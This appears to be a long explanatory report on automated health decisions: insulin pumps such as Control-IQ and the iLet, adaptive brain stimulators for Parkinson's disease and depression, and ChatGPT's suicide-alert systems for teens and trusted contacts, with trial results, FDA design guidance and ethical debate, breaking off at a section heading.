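This invented example uses a straight line through the last 15 minutes of readings in place of Control-IQ's more complex forecast. The sensor had read 146 at 2:45 a.m.

| Time | Reading | Forecast for 30 minutes later | Basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 140 | 128 | Usual rate |
| 3:15 | 128 | 104 | Reduced |
| 3:30 | 108 | 68 | Stopped |
| 3:45 | 96 | 72 | Reduced |
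| 4:00 | 90 | 78 | Reduced |

The pump stops delivering insulin at 3:30, when the sleeper's glucose is still normal. It has to act early because insulin from the previous few hours is still lowering glucose.

If the fall had continued, the sleeper would have needed sugar, which the pump can't supply. According to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, Control-IQ doesn't recognize when someone has eaten to treat a low. It may therefore respond to the rebound with more insulin and cause another low. PANTHER, which publishes guides to diabetes technology, advises users to take only 5–10 grams of carbohydrate and wait 15 minutes before taking more. A rival system, DBLG1, suggests an amount of carbohydrate to eat when it forecasts a low within 15 minutes, and allows for that carbohydrate in later doses.

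### A dinner the pump doesn't know about

Suppose someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate at 7:00 p.m. and forgets to enter it in the pump. They need one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, so the meal requires 6 units. One unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL.

- *At 7:30,* the forecast reaches 190. A full correction would be (190 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2 units, so the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units.
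- *At 8:30,* the forecast is 270. A full correction would be 4 units, but about 1 unit of earlier insulin is still active. The pump gives 60% of the remaining 3 units, or 1.8.

After an hour and a half, the corrections add up to 3 units, half of what the meal needed. Extra basal insulin makes up some of the difference, but glucose stays high for much of the evening. A more aggressive program could infer that the person had eaten and give the full dose, but that would be dangerous if the rise came from a faulty sensor or from juice taken to treat low glucose.

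A user who later remembers to enter the meal can make things worse. If they enter the whole meal at 8:35 and the pump adds the full 6 units, they will have received 9 units for a 6-unit meal. The extra 3 units could lower their glucose 120 mg/dL too far. Frimley Health's *top 10 tips on how to use the Tandem T-slim* links late meal doses to low readings afterwards.

Cambridge University Hospitals warns patients that the system responds less well to rapid changes after food or exercise, and that they must still dose for carbohydrate on time. Tandem Diabetes Care was equally firm about meals in its 2021 leaflet. In a leaflet for the newer Control-IQ+, Tandem also recommends dosing before eating, but tells people who forget "don't worry" and points to the automatic adjustments. In the leaflet's example, those adjustments limit the damage but don't replace the missed dose.

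### The two main trials

*Time in range* is the share of the day when blood glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *HbA1c* is the percentage of hemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over two or three months. The usual goal is below 7%, and only about a fifth of Americans with type 1 diabetes reach it.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ against a pump and sensor that didn't adjust insulin automatically. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested the iLet, a pump that takes over more of the dosing. People in the comparison group kept their usual treatment and used a sensor, and 30% already had a partly automated pump.

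| | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| People with the device / comparison group | 112 / 56 | 219 / 107 |
| Ages | 14–71 | 6–79 |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Time in range with the device | 61% → 71% | 51% → 65% |
| Time in range in the comparison group | 59% → 59% | 51% → 54% |
| HbA1c with the device | 7.40% → 7.06% | 7.9% → 7.3% |
| HbA1c in the comparison group | 7.40% → 7.39% | 7.7% → 7.7% |
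| Time below 54 mg/dL, device / comparison | 0.29% / 0.35% (means) | 0.3% / 0.2% (medians) |
| Severe lows, device / comparison | 0 / 0 | 10 / 3 |

Each device added 11 percentage points of time in range, or about 2.6 hours a day, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The equal gains don't make the devices equally good, because the iLet trial enrolled people with higher glucose and compared the device with a stronger alternative.

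Control-IQ also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 13 minutes a day. The iLet made no significant difference to low glucose. Severe lows, in which someone needs another person's help, occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 in the comparison group. With so few events, the true rate with the iLet could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the comparison group's, so the trial is weak evidence about the most dangerous error.

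Control-IQ worked best at night. At 5 a.m., the median time in range was 89% with it and 62% without. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) reports pooled results in which low glucose fell significantly at night but not during the day. Night suits a closed loop because people aren't eating or exercising, and they can't easily manage their own glucose while asleep.

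Ordinary users seem to benefit too. Breton and Kovatchev followed 9,451 people for a year after they switched to Control-IQ. Median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 1%. Almost all had already been using a pump that paused insulin before a forecast low, so most of the gain came from treating high glucose. The study had no comparison group and included only people with a full year of data, so it left out anyone who quit early.

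### What each design leaves to the user

| Task | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | User and clinician enter basal rates and dosing ratios | User enters body weight |
| Meals | User enters the carbohydrate and confirms a dose | User reports a usual meal, more or less |
| Extra insulin for high glucose | User can give it at any time | Pump gives it, with no manual option |
| Choosing a target | Sleep and exercise settings | 120 mg/dL, or 10 higher or lower |
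| Losing the sensor signal | Pump returns to the user's basal rates after 20 minutes | Pump uses basal rates it has learned, and corrects from finger-prick readings the user enters |

Most current systems are closer to Control-IQ. A July comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, still lists entering grams of carbohydrate as one of the user's jobs.

The iLet spares people arithmetic they often get wrong, but it leaves them little to do when they disagree with a dose. In Russell and colleagues' trial, two children had long periods of high glucose even though the pump was giving the most insulin its software allowed. Their doctors prescribed a long-acting insulin, which the children used alongside the pump.

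Users who can't change a dose directly may give the pump false information instead. The MiniMed 780G calculates meal doses from the amount of carbohydrate the user enters. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that users can get the dose they want by entering a false amount, though the manufacturer advises against it. This may help someone who knows that pizza affects them unusually, but it leaves a false food record, which could mislead a clinician who uses it to change the settings.

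An honest override can also help or harm. A Control-IQ user who knows they forgot a bolus can act on information the pump lacks, but an impatient user may add insulin before the last dose has finished working. PANTHER advises people to give manual corrections but stick to the amount the pump recommends, which already accounts for insulin that is still active.

### Type 2 diabetes and meals without announcements

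Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, which can limit the rise in blood sugar after a meal and make automation easier. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomized trials with 786 adults. Automated delivery increased time in range by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. That is twice the gain in the type 1 trials, but the comparison treatments differed. In a second review, *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) caution that the studies are few and often small.

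Control-IQ+ is now available to adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared a version in May 2025 (FDA, 2025) and granted another clearance in April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

Some systems don't need users to announce meals. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) had 26 adults use one, the CamAPS HX app, at home for eight weeks. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* describes a trial of a Cambridge system in 26 people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Their glucose was between about 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with their usual insulin. They couldn't see their sensor readings during usual treatment, so the trial compared automation with a fairly weak alternative. Each treatment lasted only 20 days.

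The evidence for the iLet in type 1 diabetes is short-term too. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (2025) reviews four studies, all lasting 13 weeks. *Closed-loop therapy*, another 2025 review, found no published analysis of the iLet's everyday use.

### Burden, trust and lost skill

The main reports of the two trials cover glucose rather than worry or effort, so their evidence about burden is indirect. The iLet's users announced about three meals a day without counting carbohydrate. Control-IQ's users pricked their fingers about once every five days, compared with once every three in the comparison group. But both devices also brought extra work. People with the iLet made 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in a comparison group half the size.

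How long people leave automation on is a rough measure of how much they trust it. In Breton and Kovatchev's data, Control-IQ managed basal insulin 94% of the time. They contrast this with a study of an earlier system, in which 30% of 92 children and young adults stopped using automation within six months. In the iLet trial, 9% stopped using the device within 13 weeks.

Users can also trust a pump selectively. *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes* quotes a young Control-IQ user who checks the pump's colored symbols before a snack. Orange means the pump is reducing insulin, and red means it has stopped delivery. The user waits to see which way glucose is heading, then decides whether the snack needs a dose. This user learns from the pump's automatic adjustments as well as relying on them.

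Skill matters most when the pump fails, and some failures are hard for software to detect. If an infusion set bends or leaks, the pump may record a dose that never reached the body. Glucose rises, so the pump gives more insulin, which doesn't arrive either. The person has to suspect the infusion set, replace it and check for ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin and can lead to a life-threatening condition called ketoacidosis. In the iLet trial, the device group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, nearly all from failed infusion sets, and the comparison group had two. The researchers required reports of failed sets only from the device group, so these counts exaggerate the difference. Still, people using the device often had to deal with a fault it couldn't fix.

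Brown and colleagues' trial included an unplanned test of losing automation. In March 2019, the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. They switched off automatic dosing for 33 people until an update was ready, a median of two weeks. They report no serious harm from the error, and nobody in the trial had a severe low. But these people had used Control-IQ for less than nine months, and most had managed a pump before. The trial can't show how someone would cope after ten years of automatic dosing, or if they had never learned to count carbohydrate.

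As with the coding assistants, researchers would have to test people without the automation to find out. iLet users would be especially useful to test, because they never enter the basal rates and meal ratios they would need if the pump broke.

### People who built their own

Some people with diabetes wanted more control than manufacturers offered and wrote their own software. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, worried that she would sleep through her glucose monitor's alarm. She and Scott Leibrand first made the alarm louder, then added glucose forecasts, and eventually connected the program to a pump. In 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS so others could build the system and choose their own glucose targets.

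These users left very few decisions to a manufacturer, but they also took on its job of finding faults. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorized combinations of devices after a patient received too much insulin and needed medical treatment.

Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) later tested an open-source system in 97 children and adults. After 24 weeks, its users spent 14 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than people with an ordinary pump and sensor, and no one in either group had a severe low. That is reassuring about the algorithm, but participants had support from a study team, which someone building a system alone might not have. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of another user-built project.

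### How regulators specify a closed loop

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on closed-loop medical devices. It covers insulin pumps, ventilators and anesthesia machines, and parts of it may apply to implanted nerve stimulators.

| What to specify | The FDA's advice | Example in an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
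| Limits | Restrict the size and rate of doses, and count what the body hasn't yet responded to | At most one automatic correction an hour |
| Starting and stopping | Define what the device must know before automation begins, and tell the user when it ends | Automation resumes when the sensor signal returns |
| *Fallback mode*, the state a device enters after it detects a fault | Keep the patient safe and let the user take over | Return to preset basal rates |
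| Alarms | Warn the user when the device nears its limits or loses control | Insulin at its maximum while glucose stays high |
| User error | Test whether people notice problems and respond correctly | Recognizing a failed infusion set |

Manufacturers also have to state who can use the device. Users of the original Control-IQ had to be at least six years old, weigh at least 55 pounds and need at least 10 units of insulin a day, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's user guide. Control-IQ+ lowered these limits to two years, 20 pounds and 5 units. When the FDA extended Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13, it also required the company to include them in a study of the device after it went on sale, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's records (2020).

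A fallback mode works well only if its settings are right. Suppose a teenager's insulin needs have doubled since a clinician last changed the basal rates. Control-IQ may partly compensate, so the old settings cause little trouble until the sensor fails and the pump returns to them.

The FDA warns of a related problem, in which automation hides a patient's decline by keeping a measurement steady. For example, an infection can increase the need for insulin. A person who dosed by hand would notice needing more, but a pump could increase the dose without the person noticing. In its guidance, the FDA therefore recommends showing users how much treatment the device is giving, as well as the glucose level or other quantity it controls.

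Manufacturers can test many faults on a computer model of a patient, or connect the real pump to the model and simulate a lost sensor signal or a large meal. This is safer than causing low blood sugar in a person, but it can't show whether a sleepy user will understand an alarm. The guidance lists four risks to look for: checking the device less often (*complacency*), trusting its information without checking it (*automation bias*), becoming less aware of the state of the patient or the device (*loss of situational awareness*), and losing the ability to make the decisions the device now makes (*skill degradation*). According to the guidance, some of these errors may appear only in real use.

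If a device's safety depends on the user stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that people can do so. The FDA also suggests letting trainees practice with failed automation and missing alarms. For instance, a new pump user could practice with a simulated infusion-set failure in which the screen shows insulin going in while glucose keeps rising.

The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how many users must respond correctly or how quickly. Each manufacturer has to choose those figures for its own device and defend them to the regulator.

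## Brain stimulators that respond to brain signals

An adaptive brain stimulator adjusts activity in the brain, whereas an insulin pump adjusts a hormone in the blood. Some experimental stimulators aim to change mood. *Deep brain stimulation* (DBS) sends electrical pulses from a generator in the chest through thin electrodes implanted deep in the brain.

Doctors use brain stimulators mostly for Parkinson's disease, which makes people slow, stiff or shaky as brain cells that produce dopamine die. Most of these patients also take levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. Each dose wears off within hours, so in one day a person may swing from stiffness to *dyskinesia*, involuntary movements caused by too much treatment. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current through these swings. An adaptive one infers from brain signals whether the person needs more or less current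 and adjusts it automatically. Raising the current when the person doesn't need it can cause dyskinesia or slurred speech, and failing to raise it when they do leaves them stiff.

### Two rules for changing the current

The usual signal is *beta activity*, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that the implanted electrodes can record while they stimulate. Beta activity tends to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff, and to weaken when levodopa or stimulation takes effect. The device therefore treats a rise in beta as a sign that the patient needs more current.

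Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe two control rules for a stimulator made by the company Medtronic:

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Beta is high | Current goes to its upper limit | Current rises gradually |
| Beta is between the thresholds | Doesn't apply | Current stays where it is |
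| Beta is low | Current goes to its lower limit | Current falls gradually |
| How long the signal must last | 0.2–0.5 seconds | 1.2–2 seconds |
| Default speed of change | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down |
| What the rule is meant to follow | Long bursts of beta | Medication taking effect and wearing off |

Suppose a patient's stimulation current can range from 2 to 3 milliamps and starts at 2, and beta stays high for one minute. The single-threshold rule raises the current to 3 almost at once and drops it back when beta falls. Under the dual-threshold rule, if a full rise takes 2.5 minutes, the current reaches only 2.4 in that minute. If beta then falls into the middle range, the current stays at 2.4 until beta leaves that range.

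### How clinicians set the levels

Clinicians first set limits on the stimulation current. The upper limit is the highest safe current that controls symptoms with few side effects when the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the lowest current that still controls symptoms when the patient is on medication.

They then use these limits to find the dual thresholds, again with the patient off medication. They hold the current at its lower limit for 30 seconds and use the average beta as the upper threshold. They repeat this at the upper limit to get the lower threshold. If beta averages 1,500 units at the lower limit and 900 at the upper one, the device will raise the current when beta is above 1,500 and lower it when beta is below 900. For the single-threshold rule, they measure beta with no current and at the upper limit, and set the threshold between the two readings. They then have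 the patient bend a wrist repeatedly for five minutes to check that the current responds. In Medtronic's main trial, further adjustments took up to two months.

Clinicians restrict the effect of a wrong guess by keeping both limits at currents the patient tolerates. Nobody in this process estimates the probability of a need or the harm of a false alarm, whereas LookOut's designer did. In earlier experiments the device could cut the current to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms came back. Safe limits also leave less room for benefit. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, programmed eight patients' devices with the dual-threshold rule, and the current varied over an average range of only 0.6 milliamps.

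### What else changes the signal

Movement and heartbeats can add electrical noise to the beta recording and make the device raise or lower the current by mistake. The dual-threshold rule is less vulnerable because a brief disturbance ends before the current has changed much.

Beta also falls during sleep. In a day's recording from one of Stanslaski and colleagues' patients, the current was lower at night for this reason. That may suit a sleeper, but weak beta doesn't establish that the person needs less treatment. A different signal can lead to the opposite response. In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2023), Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues used a faster rhythm called *gamma*, which is strong when patients move too much, and their device lowered the current when gamma was high. Gamma also weakens during sleep,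 so the three patients spent 96% of the night at the higher current.

Stimulation can hide the brain signal that a responsive stimulator relies on. Oehrn and colleagues found beta peaks in four of the five brain hemispheres they studied when stimulation was off, but during stimulation at home, beta activity reliably followed symptoms in only one.

Surgery suppresses beta for about a month. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after that, beta can drift outside the thresholds and cause the wrong adjustments, for reasons researchers don't yet understand. A threshold may therefore need changing a couple of months after it is set.

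Beta is also only a partial measure of the disease. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta explains about 17–20% of the differences in motor symptoms between patients and doesn't track tremor. Beta may be better at tracking changes within one patient, which is what an adaptive device needs, than at distinguishing between patients.

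### The ADAPT-PD trial

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the method so far. The trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on conventional stimulation. Twenty-three left before the main evaluation, many because they failed screening, for example because they had no usable signal. The other 45 tried adaptive stimulation at home. Thirty used each rule for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which.

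All of them used conventional stimulation first and knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation. The main outcome was hours of "on" time (when medication and stimulation control symptoms) without troublesome dyskinesia. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour for at least three days. The figures below come from the journal article and Medtronic's *ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, and the changes are relative to conventional stimulation.

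| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the criterion for success | 91% | 79% |
| Good "on" time per day | +1.3 hours | +0.6 hours |
| "Off" time per day | −1.6 hours | −0.7 hours |
| Electrical energy delivered | −13% | −15% |
| Battery life (median) | +5% | −4% |
| Patients with side effects from stimulation | 5 (12.5%) | 8 (22.9%) |

The success rates sound better than they are. A patient counted as a success if they lost no more than two hours of good time a day on adaptive stimulation, so the rate would have been 100% even if every patient had lost an hour and a half. The researchers also chose the two-hour limit after the trial had started, replacing one based on how much patients varied.

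The extra 1.3 hours under the dual-threshold rule is more informative, but patients knew they were on the new treatment and may have expected to feel better. Medtronic, which sponsored the trial, accepts that the trial can't show that adaptive stimulation is superior. The 1.3 hours is also an average, and patients' results varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who did better with the dual-threshold rule and 13 who did worse. With the single-threshold rule, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

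The energy savings are much smaller than the figure of about 55% that a pooled analysis of small, short studies had suggested. They also didn't reliably extend battery life, since recording brain signals can raise power use by up to about 15%.

Side effects were most common while clinicians were adjusting the settings, when about a quarter of patients had dyskinesia and almost as many had worse Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved every problem except one case of insomnia, and the device caused no serious harm during about ten months of follow-up. The trial didn't measure side effects in a similar group on conventional stimulation over the same months.

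After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, and 40 later took up extended access, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Trial*. These patients had already tolerated it during setup. Their choices are still hard to reconcile with their diaries, because about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer hours of good "on" time. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that they may have valued steadier symptoms or feeling more in control. Patients' expectations could also explain the preference. Either way, a device that maximized the good "on" time recorded in diaries would have gone against what many of these patients said they wanted.

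### Blinded comparisons

A small trial provides better evidence that the adjustments themselves can help. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) studied four men whose devices could adjust stimulation in response to gamma signals from the stimulated area or the surface of the brain. The devices alternated between adaptive and conventional stimulation every two to seven days, in random order, and the men weren't told which they were getting.

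Each man first named the symptom that bothered him most, and adaptive stimulation improved it by roughly 50%, according to NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024). It was compared with conventional settings that clinicians had spent 11 to 31 months optimizing, according to the 2023 report on three patients. In the same report, the opposite symptom didn't get worse, so the device hadn't just exchanged stiffness for dyskinesia. Wrist sensors confirmed steadier movement in the two patients whose arms were affected.

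Three of the four men could often guess when they were on adaptive stimulation because they felt better. A correct guess may have made their ratings more favorable. With only four patients, the trial can't show how many others would benefit. Setting up the stimulation for each man also took months of expert work.

While awake, the first three patients received about 15% more energy from the responsive device than from conventional stimulation, which had left them undertreated for much longer than overtreated. The responsive device therefore spent most of the day at the higher current.

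*Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* reports a blinded trial of another device, AlphaDBS, in 15 people. The device adjusts the current every minute as a linear function of average beta activity, with no threshold. Patients used adaptive and conventional stimulation at home for two weeks each. Adaptive stimulation gave 80% of them more benefit, and the same share chose it without knowing which mode it was. Those who chose it had used it for an average of 316 days at the time of the report.

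Doctors have been able to offer beta-controlled stimulation in ordinary care since January 2025. Busch and colleagues studied it in eight patients, who weren't blinded. Overall well-being improved for the group, but only three patients clearly improved individually. Six of the eight kept the adaptive mode. Getting the settings right took about seven sessions per patient.

Other researchers are trying to detect what a person is doing as well as how severe their symptoms are. Fleeting and colleagues describe a device that changes the current on one side of the brain each time the opposite leg swings forward. In a blinded comparison with conventional stimulation, it reduced falls without making other movement worse, but the study had only five participants.

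### Closed-loop treatment for depression

Conventional stimulation has a mixed record in treating depression. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Widge, Malone and Dougherty, 2018) describes dramatic early results when everyone knew who was being treated, followed by inconsistent results in controlled trials. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that two large trials stopped early because active stimulation had not clearly outperformed the control condition. Results may be mixed because patients need stimulation in different places and at different times.

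A team at the University of California, San Francisco, designed a trial to find both for each person. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021), Scangos and colleagues describe its first patient, a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They proceeded in stages:

1. Surgeons inserted ten temporary electrodes, and the team monitored her in the hospital for ten days, a design that *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* also describes.
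2. The researchers stimulated different places and asked how she felt. A site in the ventral striatum, an area involved in motivation, relieved her symptoms.
3. They compared her brain recordings with her own ratings of her symptoms. Gamma activity in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, was higher when she felt worse.
4. Surgeons replaced the temporary electrodes with a permanent device, originally developed for epilepsy, that could record from the amygdala and stimulate the ventral striatum.

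When the device detected the gamma pattern, it delivered six seconds of stimulation. It could do this up to 300 times a day, or 30 minutes in total. Her symptoms improved quickly, and within months she was in remission.

The daily limit caps her exposure, but it counts bursts regardless of how much she needs each one. If the device used all 300 by late afternoon, it couldn't treat her that evening, however bad her symptoms were. An hourly limit, like the one on Control-IQ's automatic corrections, would spread the treatment out but might withhold it during a crisis.

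The report covers one patient and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of well-timed stimulation from the effects of expectation, intensive clinical attention or stimulation regardless of timing. An inferred mood is also harder to check than a glucose reading, because the main check is what the person says, and by then the device may have changed the mood.

Progress since then has been slow. A 2025 review, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found only five studies of closed-loop stimulation for psychiatric conditions, with one to five participants each. Two studied obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the others studied depression, post-traumatic stress and binge eating. In a newer OCD trial that Fleeting and colleagues describe, 12 people have had temporary electrodes implanted. A computer model could detect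 when symptoms were severe, but the best signals differed from person to person. If depression is similar, clinicians will have to search for the best signals in each patient, which includes the extra surgery.

### Does a device that decides weaken agency?

With conventional stimulation, a patient reports how they feel and a clinician changes the settings. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* points out that a closed-loop device takes its feedback from the brain instead, and might act before a symptom appears. Each adjustment then no longer involves the patient's judgment.

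In *A Threat to Autonomy?* (2015), the philosopher Frederic Gilbert argues that people may come to rely too heavily on implants that predict events in their brains and advise them what to do. A device that also acts on its predictions could suppress behavior before the person has had a chance to consider it.

Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded brain activity from people with Parkinson's disease during a card game and found a slow rhythm, theta, linked to risky choices. The researchers then stimulated nine patients' brains for one second whenever theta rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. The patients became more cautious than they were without stimulation. Someone with a gambling problem might welcome such a device, but it would influence their choices as they made them.

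Goering, Klein, Dougherty and Widge (2017) reply in *Staying in the Loop* that nobody exercises agency alone. Friends and relatives notice when a person is becoming ill, remind them what they care about, and sometimes step in. Such help can support or stifle agency, depending on whether it serves the person's own aims and responds to their objections. They argue that a stimulator can play a similar part, and that designers should keep the patient involved in how it works.

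The two views differ more in their starting points than on the facts. Gilbert starts from an independent decision that the device might preempt, while Goering and colleagues start from someone whose depression may already have taken away the ability to act on their decisions. Both would object to a device that followed its settings against the patient's considered wishes.

### What patients report

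*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert et al., 2019) supports both sides. It reports interviews with six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them of likely seizures. Some felt more confident and in control, but the device could also cause severe distress and a feeling of lost control. The implant gave warnings but did not stimulate the brain, so the study tests Gilbert's worry about prediction more directly than the one about automatic action.

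In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One suggested that patients would see a tremor as a malfunction but mood as part of who they are. These researchers were imagining how patients feel, and patients have sometimes answered differently. According to *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, people with psychiatric conditions who were considering stimulation said in recent interviews that they weren't very worried it would change their identity.

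That study also supports the relational view. Relatives helped patients make sense of changes in themselves, even changes everyone had expected and wanted. One patient recovered enough to care for an aging partner. But successful treatment sometimes created new tensions in families, so relationships aren't automatically a safeguard.

*Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery to six months after. They came to feel more in control of their lives and to want less control over the stimulator. Neither change depended on how much their movement improved. They seem to have cared more about what the treatment let them do than about adjusting it themselves. ADAPT-PD still let patients pause the adaptive mode at any time, which restored their old constant settings.

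That override suits Parkinson's disease because patients can usually tell when they are stiff. It is less reliable for mood. Someone who is deeply depressed may lack the will to press a button, and someone whom stimulation has made overconfident may see no reason to. A patient could instead agree on limits in advance, while well, and name a relative or clinician who may ask for the device to be turned down. This form of advance permission would also give other people a role, as Goering and colleagues propose.

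Some people can't tell their own mood from a stimulated one, even with a conventional device. In interviews by Klein, Goering and colleagues (2016), a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years wondered whether his behavior with other people came from the device, his depression or himself. Scangos's patient, who gave her name as Sarah, told reporters that she couldn't feel the bursts, but she thought she could tell within about 15 minutes that one had occurred because she felt more alert and positive.

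Researchers could easily test her impression by withholding some bursts at random, as micro-randomized trials do with phone prompts, and asking her to guess which ones she had received. If she couldn't tell, she could at least check a record of when the device had fired. But the record wouldn't settle whether a good mood was her own. Many people on antidepressants see their improvement as a return to themselves, and a patient might reasonably say the same of stimulation.

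People's reliance on a device also matters when support for it ends. One woman in Gilbert's study had come to feel that her implant was part of her, and she lost it after its manufacturer ran out of money. Fleeting and colleagues warn that participants in brain-implant trials can face the same problem, because insurers may refuse to pay for a new battery or repairs to an experimental device. In a US survey they cite, 77% of people disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a device that helps them.

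## Chatbots that alert others when a user seems in danger

A chatbot that detects talk of suicide can offer only words, whereas a brain stimulator that detects low mood treats the patient directly. But the company that runs the chatbot can also tell a parent or a friend. Since September 2025, OpenAI has built two alert systems for ChatGPT, one for teenagers and one for adults. An alert may reveal something the user has told nobody else, so a false alarm can do more lasting harm than an ordinary unwanted notification.

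### From a conversation to an alert

When someone writes about wanting to die, ChatGPT first responds to that person. OpenAI trains it to reply supportively and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI admits that ChatGPT fails to do this 9% of the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

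Involving someone else takes more steps. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes them for adults:

1. The user names one adult in the app's settings, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If they flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
4. Trained reviewers read the conversation and judge how serious it is.
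5. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in.

The third step, a warning to the user, gives them a chance to call the friend first, and ChatGPT suggests ways to start that conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says no reviewer sees the user's chat and no alert goes out unless the user has received this warning.

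Teenagers have a different system, which OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes:

| | Teen with a linked parent | Adult with a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees beforehand | Parent and teen accept the link, which turns alerts on | The user picks a contact, who accepts |
| What can lead to an alert | Signs of self-harm or disordered eating, and some concerns about violence | Talk of suicide |
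| Human review | Always for self-harm and disordered eating | Always |
| Warning to the user | OpenAI describes none | Before the review |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern, without a transcript | The general reason, without a transcript |
| Who can end it | Either one, but the parent hears if the teen does | Either one |

For a teen without a linked parent, or an adult without a contact, the process stops at ChatGPT's own reply.

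OpenAI has changed its plans for contacting emergency services. In August 2025 it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The next month, it promised to try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if that failed, to contact the authorities when harm was imminent. Its current help pages on the two alert systems don't mention OpenAI contacting the authorities, and tell parents and contacts to call emergency services themselves. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people, but directs users at risk of suicide to emergency help. Unlike a watch that can send its location when it calls an ambulance, a chat account may not reveal where its owner is.

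Speed matters because a crisis can be short. *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* quotes a letter in which experts wrote that the most dangerous crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. When parental alerts launched, OpenAI expected them to arrive hours after a flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. OpenAI now aims to review alerts to trusted contacts in under an hour. That pace may be hard to sustain. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

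### When the system also guesses the user's age

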